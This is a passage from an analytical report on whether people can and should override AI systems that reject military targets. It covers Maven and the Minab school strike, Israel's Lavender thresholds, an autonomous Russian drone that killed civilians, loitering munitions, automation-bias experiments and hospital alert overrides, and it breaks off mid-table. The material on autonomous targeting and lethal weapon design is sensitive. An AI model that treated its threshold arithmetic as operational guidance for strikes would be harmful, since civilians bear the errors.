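These descriptions are mostly about finding and ranking targets. They don't cover what a commander sees when the system holds a reason not to attack, or whether the fourth step is still possible then. Vice Admiral Whitworth, who ran the agency in charge of Maven's image recognition, gave one hint in 2025. He put Maven's capacity at 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets on the battlefield", as quoted in Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), but didn't explain whether the software or its users do the dismissing. He had also praised a targeting team of only 20 people. If such a team had to check 1,000 decisions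 in an hour, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

Fixed sites such as bases follow a slower route. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), Central Command keeps a list that the US has compiled over decades, and military lawyers scrutinise it. People check the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they normally ask for a further review. Image software compares old and new satellite pictures for changes only at that stage.

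### Two warnings about Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Tomahawks are cruise missiles, not drones, but the case is relevant because the failures came earlier, in the intelligence and the target list.

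The school had once been part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite pictures show that it gained a separate entrance between mid-2015 and early 2016. An outdoor play area was visible by 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

An analyst noticed the changes and flagged them in 2019, but in a digital tool that wasn't connected to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises the Los Angeles Times' reporting, adds that staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years late.

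The other warning did reach senior officers, according to CNN. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told the network that commanders ignored alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform to verify old intelligence again, for "expediency". Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026) adds that the officers received messages that the intelligence behind the target list "needed to be re-vetted". They put the proposed targets on a strike list anyway because they did not want to delay the lists at the start of the war.

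If CNN's sources are right, this comes close to an override. An alert that the evidence is too old is a kind of "cannot tell", and the commanders went ahead despite it. An override is not proven, because nobody has established that a commander saw an alert on this particular site. A general message that many entries need checking is much easier to ignore than a red box over one building. It is also unknown whether the platform required anyone to dismiss the alert before continuing, or recorded who did.

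The analyst's note would have been a stronger reason to call off the strike because it concerned the site itself, but the commanders never saw it, so they could not have overridden it.

More evidence would have resolved the "cannot tell" in this case. Albergotti points out that an internet search could have revealed the school. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, far beyond the limit in the 2015 instruction on civilian-harm estimates. An optional procedure called target vetting checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, but The Decoder could not establish whether Central Command used it. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

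### What part did AI play at Minab?

The early accounts mostly blamed people. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the analysts who had built the target list and missed the changes at the site. Klare quotes a March New York Times report in which officials considered new technology an unlikely cause of the error.

Bloomberg later published a different account, based on officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation. They said some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on AI, especially Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* summarises Bloomberg's report, which also blamed cuts in civilian-protection staff and the order for an overwhelming first assault. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human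 Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site.

Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence. It says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Analysts could have listed the compound years ago, Maven could have moved it up the ranking in February, and staff could have assumed the entry was sound because no warning appeared. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that nothing in the reporting shows that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school. The later account probably deserves more weight because its sources, though anonymous, had worked on the investigation.

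Bloomberg's report is harder to reconcile with CNN's. In one, staff wrongly expected the software to warn them, and in the other, a platform issued warnings that commanders ignored. Both could be true if the alerts appeared in a different system from the one staff were watching, or went to different people. It isn't clear from the public accounts whether either happened. This matters because better warnings would help with the first problem but not the second.

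Palantir has since built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it, which this report counts as a way for software to reject a target. There is no public information on whether a commander can override such a rejection.

### The unpublished investigation

The Pentagon's report could show who saw the alerts, but it had not come out by late October. In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a follow-up for CNN, Cohen reports that military analysts finished the first two stages of the damage assessment within a week and concluded that the US was responsible. The third stage, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency normally reviews all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July because nobody had ordered it.

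Cohen's sources call that unprecedented for such a prominent strike, and one accuses Central Command of blocking anyone from looking into it. But a US official says a separate, independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage. The investigators submitted their findings in April, and the official attributes the delay since then to failures that went back years and needed further examination.

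In October, advisers to Hegseth told Pentagon staff that they planned to hold the report until at least after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times. Both the House and Senate defence bills contained provisions to force its release. A UN-backed mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, specifically an indiscriminate attack.

### A strike with no record of the software

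An earlier case suggests that the US military may be unable to count overrides. On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Central Command's technology chief, Schuyler Moore, told Bloomberg that Maven's image recognition had helped identify targets. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian that night.

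When Airwars and The Independent asked about AI, a military spokesperson first said there was no indication that it was used at any point in the targeting. The spokesperson then wrote that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. If the military can't tell whether recognition software contributed to a strike, it presumably can't tell whether the software gave the car a low score or whether anyone overrode that score.

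Investigations after a strike don't supply the missing information. Airwars has read hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used in choosing the target. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which Whitworth ran, has since introduced a standard label for intelligence produced with AI. The label would help establish that a strike used AI, but a label on a finished product would not necessarily show which candidates the software had rejected.

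### The Somalia figures

The only study that compares civilian harm before and after Maven's arrival in a war covers Somalia. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, used Airwars' records of alleged US strikes for the two years on either side of December 2017, when Maven reached an airbase there. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures:

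| | Two years before | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the larger number of strikes and 19 from a higher death toll per strike. Maven may have contributed to the number of strikes, since one of its purposes was to find more targets.

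In March 2017, President Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Until then, a strike required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Brian Castner of Amnesty International told Democracy Now! that the change had made "a huge difference" to civilian casualties. Under the looser standard, many strikes that would previously have been rejected no longer were, much as happens when a confidence threshold is lowered. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors.

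These causes are hard to separate because the "before" period includes the nine months between the rule change and Maven, when the looser rules already applied. The strike counts are also uncertain. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that several countries' forces operate in Somalia, and that broad criteria for inclusion can lead trackers to attribute another country's strike to the United States.

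Katrina Manson reports that analysts in Somalia soon stopped using Maven's first algorithms, which is another reason to doubt that its recognition software drove the increase. If she is right, those algorithms would have had little effect on whom US forces attacked.

Shabibi concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that conclusion, but they don't show that Maven caused the extra deaths, and Shabibi doesn't claim that they do. The figures don't cover rejections. Nobody outside the military knows how often Maven failed to confirm a target in Somalia, or what the commander did next.

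### Israel's changing thresholds

The Israeli army has reportedly used two systems to propose targets in Gaza, the Gospel (Habsora) mainly for buildings and Lavender for people. Most of the public information about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine and Local Call in 2024. The Guardian also published their accounts.

According to these officers, Lavender rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. Anyone above a threshold became a potential target. At one stage the list of potential targets had 37,000 names, but its length depended on where the army set the threshold. When the army defined a militant more broadly, the software also picked out police officers and civil defence workers.

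The army approved Lavender for wide use after a sample check found it about 90% accurate. If that rate held for the whole list of 37,000 people, about 3,700 were on it by mistake. One officer, quoted by Airwars, recalled spending 20 seconds on each target, dozens of times a day, and adding nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". Reviewers reportedly often checked only that the target was a man.

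The officers were therefore approving people the software had already accepted, and they describe no attacks on people it had rejected. Because the army could lower the threshold for acceptance, it did not need to override individual rejections.

The army reportedly also raised its limits on civilian deaths. Two officers recalled that in the first weeks of the war it allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a junior militant, when it had previously allowed none. It reportedly accepted more than 100 on several occasions when the target was a senior commander. Like a lower threshold, the higher limits allowed attacks that would previously have been rejected, without anyone having to override a rejection.

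The closest thing to a visible rejection comes from a tool that a senior Israeli military source described to the press. It estimated how many civilians remained in a building after warnings to leave, and displayed green, yellow or red. A red signal would be a clear objection to a strike, but there is no public information on who could approve a strike after a red signal, or how often they did.

Some human rejections seem not to have been recorded in the software. After the May 2021 conflict, a review by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America found that the Gospel had data on targets but none on what was not a target. Analysts had discarded the intelligence on places they had examined and ruled out. The software could not learn from those decisions, and nobody could later compare them with what the army attacked.

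Software on Israeli drones may also filter targets before any person is involved. According to army documents that Haaretz obtained in 2026, Hermes drones over Gaza carried a system called Server in the Sky. It classified what the cameras captured and selected which information to send to command centres and troops.

The army disputes this account of Lavender. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, it told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also says that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and that its attacks comply with the principle of proportionality. The two sides disagree more about whether officers had time to follow such rules than about whether the rules exist. The target files might settle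 the question, but they are not public.

### A target chosen by the pilot

The most common use of AI on attack drones in Ukraine is to steer the drone for the last few seconds, after a pilot has found a target through the drone's camera and marked it. This helps because jamming often cuts the radio link near the target. Ukraine's defence ministry reported in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year.

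The software on such a drone can reject a target only in a limited sense, by failing to lock on to it or by losing the lock. In the ministry's September tests, each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. If the lock fails, the pilot can presumably still fly the drone into the target by hand, as pilots did before the software existed. That would be an override, although pilots probably don't think of it as one.

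This works only while the pilot has a link to the drone. If jamming cuts the link before the software locks onto the target, the pilot can neither mark the target again nor steer. If jamming cuts it afterwards, the drone continues and the pilot can no longer stop it, even if a child runs into the road. But the pilot saw this particular target and decided to attack it a few seconds earlier.

### The drone with no link

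On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian drones flew into Zaporizhzhia with no pilot in control. Their operators had sent them towards a petrol station 14 km from the front line, and onboard software had to select what to hit. One drone missed, struck the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men aged 41 and 48.

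The New York Times got this account from Ukrainian officers and investigators who had examined the wreckage. The drones had video cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. Two carried small, unencrypted commercial computers, so specialists could read the terrain images used for navigation and the code that specified what to attack. The target was most likely the station's propane tanks. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting.

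The drone presumably flew past anything that did not resemble the targets its software was trained on, which was its only form of rejection. It seems to have identified its target and then missed, so the recognition may have worked. A person watching the video might have seen people nearby and called off the attack, but there was no link for sending the drone a command.

Without a link to the drone, nobody can override a rejection or stop an attack. People then control the drone only through the settings they choose before launch, such as the kinds of target, the confidence threshold, the search area and the length of the flight.

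Suppose the commander in the lorry example had sent such a drone with a threshold of 0.80. The drone scores the lorry at 0.58 and flies on, and the analyst cannot send it the patrol's report of seeing rockets. With a threshold of 0.50, the drone attacks, possibly after the lorry has reached the first houses. The commander has to weigh both risks when setting the threshold, before knowing that there will be a lorry, a tarpaulin or a patrol report.

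Another setting determines what the drone does if it finds no match before its battery or fuel runs out. It might crash in a field, destroy itself in the air or dive at preset coordinates. In the last case, the drone would attack even though its software had found no match. There is no public information about what the Zaporizhzhia drones would have done.

Armed forces have other ways to deal with jamming. Both sides fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, and Russia has used networks in which nearby drones relay each other's signals. These methods can keep a pilot in control, who can then still override a rejection or stop a strike. But a drone without a radio link also has a military advantage, because it has no radio signal that could reveal its operator's location.

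From a distance, a drone that tracks a target its pilot chose can look identical to one that selects its own. The airframe, camera and computer may all be the same, and the difference is in the software and in whether a person made the final choice. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators could tell which kind they had only because the computer survived and was unencrypted. They learned what the drone was looking for but, as far as is public, not how it scored the objects it passed.

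### Loitering munitions and the abort button

Loitering munitions are expendable aircraft that circle over an area, find a target and explode on it. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogued 24 types that at least 16 countries had acquired. Manufacturers advertise most of them as keeping a human in the loop, meaning that an operator must authorise an attack on a target the system has found. The operator watches through a two-way data link and can "abort" or "wave off" the attack if the situation changes.

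We can't infer from an abort function what happens when the munition fails to recognise a target that the operator wants to hit. Some types may let the operator steer by hand, while others may attack only what their software has accepted. Bode and Watts found little public detail about how operators control these weapons, so they call on states to release more.

They also doubt that the advertised control is always real. An operator may have only a short time and a small video image to judge a target the software has proposed, which could make the control "more nominal than meaningful". An operator who wanted to overrule a rejection would face the same limits. The Harpy, the radar-hunting munition described earlier, is usually cited as the exception to human authorisation, though it is unclear whether any force has used it in its autonomous mode.

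In a Swedish demonstration in January 2026, a drone autonomously selected and struck a target while a pilot with a continuous connection stood by and did not intervene. The drone came from BAE Systems Bofors' ALMA programme and used software from the Swedish company Scaleout Systems. It flew over a test range, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* reports that people had set the mission's limits beforehand, including a map, and that a user pressed a button to start it.

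The standby pilot could presumably have stopped the attack, but it is less clear whether the pilot could have chosen a lower-ranked object or something outside the map. A low rank is not quite a rejection, because the drone might attack that object next. The map could be a binding limit if the software refused to go beyond it. TechRadar doesn't report whether the pilot could change the ranking or the map in flight, and BAE's account of the event doesn't mention the strike. The software ran on the drone itself, so the drone could in principle have continued without the link. The pilot would then have been unable to intervene, and only the limits chosen before take-off would have applied.

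## Does letting people override rejections reduce mistakes?

Letting people override rejections can reduce the number of valid targets missed, but it can also add strikes that the system was right to reject. The invented numbers below illustrate what someone would need to know to judge whether overrides do more good than harm.

Suppose people propose 1,000 targets, of which 900 are lawful and 100 are not. The software rejects 80 of the unlawful targets and, by mistake, 90 of the lawful ones. Reviewers look at all 170 rejections. They override 63 of the 90 mistaken rejections and 20 of the 80 correct ones.

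| | Lawful targets attacked | Lawful targets missed | Unlawful targets attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without overrides | 810 | 90 | 20 |
| With overrides | 873 | 27 | 40 |

Three quarters of these reviewers' overrides were correct, and the total number of mistakes fell from 110 to 67, but the number of unlawful strikes doubled.

### When an override is worth the risk

Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *k* be the number of missed lawful strikes that would be as bad as one wrongful strike, and let *p* be the chance that a rejected target is lawful, given everything the reviewer knows.

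- Accepting the rejection is a mistake only if the target is lawful, so its expected cost is *p* × 1.
- Overriding the rejection is a mistake only if the target is unlawful, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *k*.

Overriding has the lower expected cost when (1 − *p*) × *k* < *p*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *k* ÷ (*k* + 1)

If striking an unlawful target and sparing a lawful one are equally bad, a reviewer should override a rejection whenever the target is more likely lawful than not. If a wrongful strike is 10 times as bad, the reviewer needs to be 91% sure the target is lawful, and if it is 100 times as bad, 99% sure.

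In the example, the overrides led to 63 more lawful strikes and 20 more unlawful ones. If an unlawful strike is *k* times as bad as a missed lawful one, the overrides are worthwhile only if *k* is below 63/20, or 3.15. Anyone who puts *k* at four or more should prefer that these reviewers had no power to override.

The right value of *k* varies from case to case. If the launcher is about to fire on troops, missing it is costly and *k* is lower. If the crew can follow the lorry and attack it later, missing it now costs little and *k* is higher. (Whether the law allows a commander to weigh the two mistakes in this way is a separate question.)

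The figure of 3.15 is the product of two ratios:

(wrong rejections ÷ right rejections) × (share of wrong rejections overridden ÷ share of right rejections overridden) = (90 ÷ 80) × (0.70 ÷ 0.25) = 1.125 × 2.8 = 3.15

The first ratio depends on the software and the proposals, and the second on the reviewers. Suppose improved software rejects only 30 lawful targets and still rejects 80 unlawful ones. The same reviewers would then override 21 wrong rejections and 20 right ones, which is worthwhile only if *k* is below 1.05. Better software therefore makes overriding less worthwhile unless the reviewers improve too. Reviewers who learned from an old version that its rejections were often wrong could do more harm after an update.

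The same method works for the lorry. In the invented traffic used earlier to explain thresholds, 40 of the 104 vehicles that scored between 0.50 and 0.80 were launchers, so the odds that the lorry is a launcher are 0.625 to 1. On the score alone, an override would make sense only if missing a launcher were worse than destroying a civilian lorry. If the patrol is ten times as likely to report rockets when the lorry is a launcher as when it isn't, its report raises the odds to 6.25 to 1, a probability of about 86%. An override would then make sense if *k* is 6, but not if it is 10.

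### When the proposer is also the reviewer

The reviewers in the example caught 60 of the 80 unlawful targets, which is plausible only if they looked at them afresh. Each was on the list because somebody had judged it worth attacking. If the same person reviews the rejection using the same video, whatever misled them the first time will probably mislead them again. At the extreme, a proposer who stands by every proposal overrides all 170 rejections, and the software has no effect.

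Errors are correlated when one person's mistake makes another's more likely. This can happen when two people watch the same blurred picture or rely on the same false tip, or when one is reluctant to contradict the other. An armed drone's crew is especially exposed to this problem because it may carry out most of the strike chain itself.

The standard analysis of how to combine fallible judgements comes from economics. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, which became a journal article in 1986, compared two ways of choosing projects. In a "polyarchy", a project goes ahead if either of two firms accepts it. In a "hierarchy", it needs the approval of two bureaus in turn. If each accepts a given project with probability *p* (a different *p* from the one above), the chances that it goes ahead are:

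- either approval is enough: *p* + (1 − *p*) × *p* = 2*p* − *p*²
- both approvals are needed: *p*²

The difference is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is positive unless *p* is 0 or 1. If *p* is 50%, the project has a 75% chance of being accepted in a polyarchy and a 25% chance in a hierarchy. The formula applies to both good and bad projects, so a polyarchy accepts more of both.

An advisory rejection works like a polyarchy, because a target goes ahead if either the software passes it or a reviewer overrides the rejection. If rejections are binding and a person also reviews every target afresh, the system works like a hierarchy, because both must approve a target. The table applies both arrangements to the 1,000 targets, assuming that reviewers would judge the targets the software passed as accurately as those it rejected.

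| Rule | Lawful targets attacked | Unlawful targets attacked | Best if *k* is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The software or a reviewer must approve | 873 | 40 | below 3.15 |
| The software alone decides | 810 | 20 | between 3.15 and 16.2 |
| The software and a reviewer must both approve | 567 | 5 | above 16.2 |

Requiring both approvals prevents three quarters of the unlawful strikes that the software alone would let through, but it prevents 243 lawful ones too. Sah and Stiglitz also showed that a polyarchy does better, relative to a hierarchy, when more of the initial projects are good. The case for allowing overrides is therefore strongest when the proposed targets are sound and weakest when staff are rushing to fill a list, which may be just when commanders most want that power.

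These figures assume that the reviewer and the software make mistakes independently. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, extended the model to linked errors and proved that such links weaken the protection of requiring everyone's approval. They then collected 174,384 accept-or-reject votes from 28 language models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. Among openly available models from different families, the correlation between errors averaged about 0.6, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. When they asked the same model again, the correlation was typically close to 1, and taking the majority of three answers barely improved the result.

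The proof applies to any judges, including people, but the measurements cover only AI models. The measurements are most relevant to the analyst in the earlier section who repeats a question until a chatbot identifies a launcher. Each new answer comes from the same model looking at the same picture, so it adds very little evidence.

### What people do when a machine disagrees

The arithmetic treats the reviewers' accuracy as fixed. In practice, a red "no" on the screen may itself change what a reviewer believes.

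The experiment closest to a drone strike is by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants played the operator of an armed drone in 12 rounds:

1. They saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians.
2. One image reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried.
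3. A robot gave its own opinion. It warned participants that it could be wrong, but they didn't know that its opinions were random.
4. They could keep or change their answer, and then fired a missile or withdrew.

| | First experiment (135 people, in a laboratory) | Second experiment (423 people, online) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed their answer after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their answer after the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
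| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final answers that were correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants therefore gave up many correct answers because of advice that contained no information. Those who kept their answer had initially been more confident in it, and those who thought the robot was intelligent were more likely to change theirs. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen.

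Real recognition software should do better than chance, so deferring to it would reduce accuracy less than it did in the experiment. The participants were students and online volunteers, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble military target identification. The result is good evidence that unsure people defer to a machine they know little about, but much weaker evidence of what proportion of trained crews would do so.

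Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a more military task. They asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds, then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which was right or wrong at random. They changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. This figure can't be compared directly with Holbrook's, because it includes rounds in which the advice matched the first answer.

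Participants who had got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, against more than 25% for those who had got none right. The estimated rate also varied with background in AI. It was 20% for people with the least, peaked at 25% for those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16% for those with the most. A short course on AI could therefore make reviewers more deferential before further training made them less so, although the study compared different people and didn't follow anyone through a course.

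Soldiers may also behave differently from the public. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the aircraft task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. When only the rounds with wrong advice are counted, the estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

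Training is a plausible reason for the gap, but the study can't establish it. The cadets started out much better at the task, getting 77% of practice answers right, compared with 52% for the other group. The researchers adjusted for this, but not for everything else that might be different about people who choose a military academy. The cadets also took the test three years after the other group, when AI was more familiar.

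The researchers also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that people reject good advice more often than they follow bad advice. It is hard to conclude much from these figures because the totals are close to the number of easier rounds with AI advice, so they probably include many in which the first answer already matched the advice and there was nothing to change.

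The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" as when it was still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%), and whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. A rejection screen that shows how well the software has performed in similar conditions might therefore help reviewers decide when to defer.

### Advice to hold fire and advice to attack

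Most worries about automation bias concern software that recommends an attack, as in the 20-second reviews an Israeli officer described. People may respond differently to a rejection, which is advice to hold fire.

Unlike the main results of the two aircraft studies, Holbrook and colleagues' results separate the two kinds of advice. In both of their experiments, participants who had first said "enemy" changed their minds more readily than those who had first said "civilian", so the robot had more influence when it advised restraint. The researchers attribute this to a reluctance to kill, even in a simulation.

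If the same is true of military reviewers, they would accept most rejections, including many wrong ones, and the risk of too many overrides would be smaller than calculated. But a real crew may have troops to protect, a commander waiting for an answer, or an hour already spent following the target. Each of these could make the crew more likely to attack, and the volunteers faced none of them.

In real incidents, people have also disregarded machine output that gave them reason to hold fire. Kahn and colleagues cite the US warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgement. This is closer to an override than anything documented in recent drone warfare, although it happened in air defence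 and the crew rejected an identification rather than a formal rejection of a target. The commanders who reportedly ignored alerts before the Minab strike were also under pressure to act quickly.

Fear of blame could make an officer more or less likely to override a rejection. Kahn and colleagues note that people usually judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action. Accepting a rejection is inaction, so an officer who fears blame may prefer it. But in a unit that punishes missed targets more than wrongful strikes, the same officer might override the rejection.

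Self-reports are a poor guide here. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of advisers in military moral decisions, no participant advised by a robot reported blindly following it, and several said they didn't trust a computer's morals. But few people would admit to blind obedience, and moral advice may be easier to dismiss than a claim about what is in a picture.

### What false alarms do in hospitals

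Hospitals have records of what happens after software issues thousands of warnings, whereas armed forces have published no such records. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the software may warn of an allergy, a dangerous combination of drugs or a dose too high for the patient's kidneys. The doctor can usually override the warning, often after choosing a reason from a list.

Doctors override most alerts about drug combinations. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated an average override rate of 79.8%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and found a pooled rate of 90%.

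A high override rate isn't necessarily a problem, because many of the alerts are wrong or irrelevant. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians or pharmacists had mostly checked the overrides afterwards. The share they judged appropriate varied widely by type of alert:

| Type of alert | Overrides judged appropriate |
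| --- | --- |
| Allergy | 63–100% |
| Dose | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 27–88% |
| Older patients | 14–57% |
| Drug combination | 0–95% |

A single rule for all alerts would therefore be a mistake, and a single rule for all kinds of target rejection probably would be too. All five studies in the review that looked at harm found more of it after inappropriate overrides.

Frequent false alarms may turn overriding into a habit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how clinicians who override by reflex can miss the alerts that matter. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, reviewers judged only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant. At that rate, a doctor sees about 13 irrelevant alerts for every relevant one and has little reason to read the next one carefully.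 The sample came from drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the relevant share of all alerts may be higher.

There is some evidence that prescribers override a larger share of alerts when they receive more of them. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers three years of warnings about drugs that can harm the kidneys. Prescribers with more than 20 warnings overrode 90.5% of them, and the rest overrode 70% on average. The two groups may have had different patients, so the difference doesn't prove that repeated warnings caused more overriding. In a sample of 289 overrides, only 29.4% were appropriate. But frequent overriders can still be right more often than not. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates in a group of primary care practices, and found 68.2%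 of them appropriate.

False alarms make any given rejection more likely to be wrong, which makes overriding more reasonable. But they may also weaken the case for overriding by making reviewers worse at telling right rejections from wrong ones. If the reviewers in the example became careless and overrode 81 of the 90 wrong rejections and 64 of the 80 right ones, overriding would be worthwhile only if *k* in the earlier formula were below about 1.3.

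The comparison with drones holds best for software that sends one team many rejections, most of them wrong. It is weaker in several other respects:

- A doctor can often watch the patient and stop the drug. "Will monitor" is one of the most common reasons for an override, and there is no equivalent after a missile has hit.
- The doctor is trying to help the person at risk. A commander is trying to destroy the target, and the civilians nearby are usually strangers.
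- Doctors can see many alerts in a week. A drone crew that sees one rejection a month is unlikely to develop the same habit.

It is also unclear how much the drug alerts achieve. In *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, Holbrook (a different Holbrook), Silva and colleagues (2025) found eight suitable studies with 43,413 patients. The alerts modestly changed what doctors prescribed but did not significantly reduce harmful drug interactions. That could be because doctors override good alerts, or because many alerts were not worth heeding.

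### Time, fresh evidence and a second reviewer

There is little direct evidence that more time alone reduces mistakes. In the drone experiment, participants could look at the final image for as long as they liked, and most still gave in to a robot that gave random answers. The symbol they needed was no longer visible, so extra time gave them nothing new to check. In the aircraft study, people changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined time pressure with more obscured pictures, so the study doesn't show the effect of time pressure alone.

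When reviewers deliberate may matter more than how much time they have. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making reviewers deliberate before they see the software's advice, or showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which encouraging analytical thinking reduced overtrust, but the task was planning healthy meals. A drone crew could record what they see and how sure they are before the score appears. Someone examining the decision later could then tell whether the crew had their own reason for it or had only reacted to the score.

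Reviewers still need time to find and check evidence. Military Times reported that the researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a hearing of a US congressional human rights commission in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". Mysyshyn wants armed forces to test their systems under realistic time pressure. A test in a quiet office would probably make reviewers look better than they are. Bode and Watts (2021) reached a similar view in *Meaning-less Human Control* by studying air defence systems. They argue that operators need to understand how the software decides, including its known weaknesses, to understand the situation, and to be able to question the output. An analyst who doesn't know that a tarpaulin can lower a score doesn't adequately understand how the software decides, however much time is available.

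The best-supported approach is to have reviewers check the software's output against fresh evidence. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs for reducing automation bias get people to verify the output independently. This makes sense because a reviewer can be more accurate than the software only by having information it lacks or by interpreting the same information better.

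Such knowledge can strongly affect overrides in hospitals. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings that a patient's genes make certain painkillers riskier. Clinicians accepted 63% of them, far more than the usual rate for drug alerts. When the patient had taken such a painkiller before, they overrode 60% of the warnings. These figures imply a rate of about 4% for the other patients. The clinicians were clearly responding to the patient's history and not dismissing warnings automatically, although having taken a drug without trouble doesn't prove that it is safe.

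A force would also need to learn how often its software wrongly rejects targets. Lowrance and colleagues propose that analysts regularly check raw imagery, without cues from the software, to find targets it has missed. Such checks could supply a real figure to replace the 90 wrong rejections in the example. Without them, reviewers might judge the software mainly by the errors they remember.

A second reviewer helps only if their errors are at least partly independent of the first reviewer's. The table uses the same 170 rejections as before and the same accuracy for each new reviewer.

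| Who must approve an override | Lawful targets gained | Unlawful targets added | Worthwhile if *k* is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
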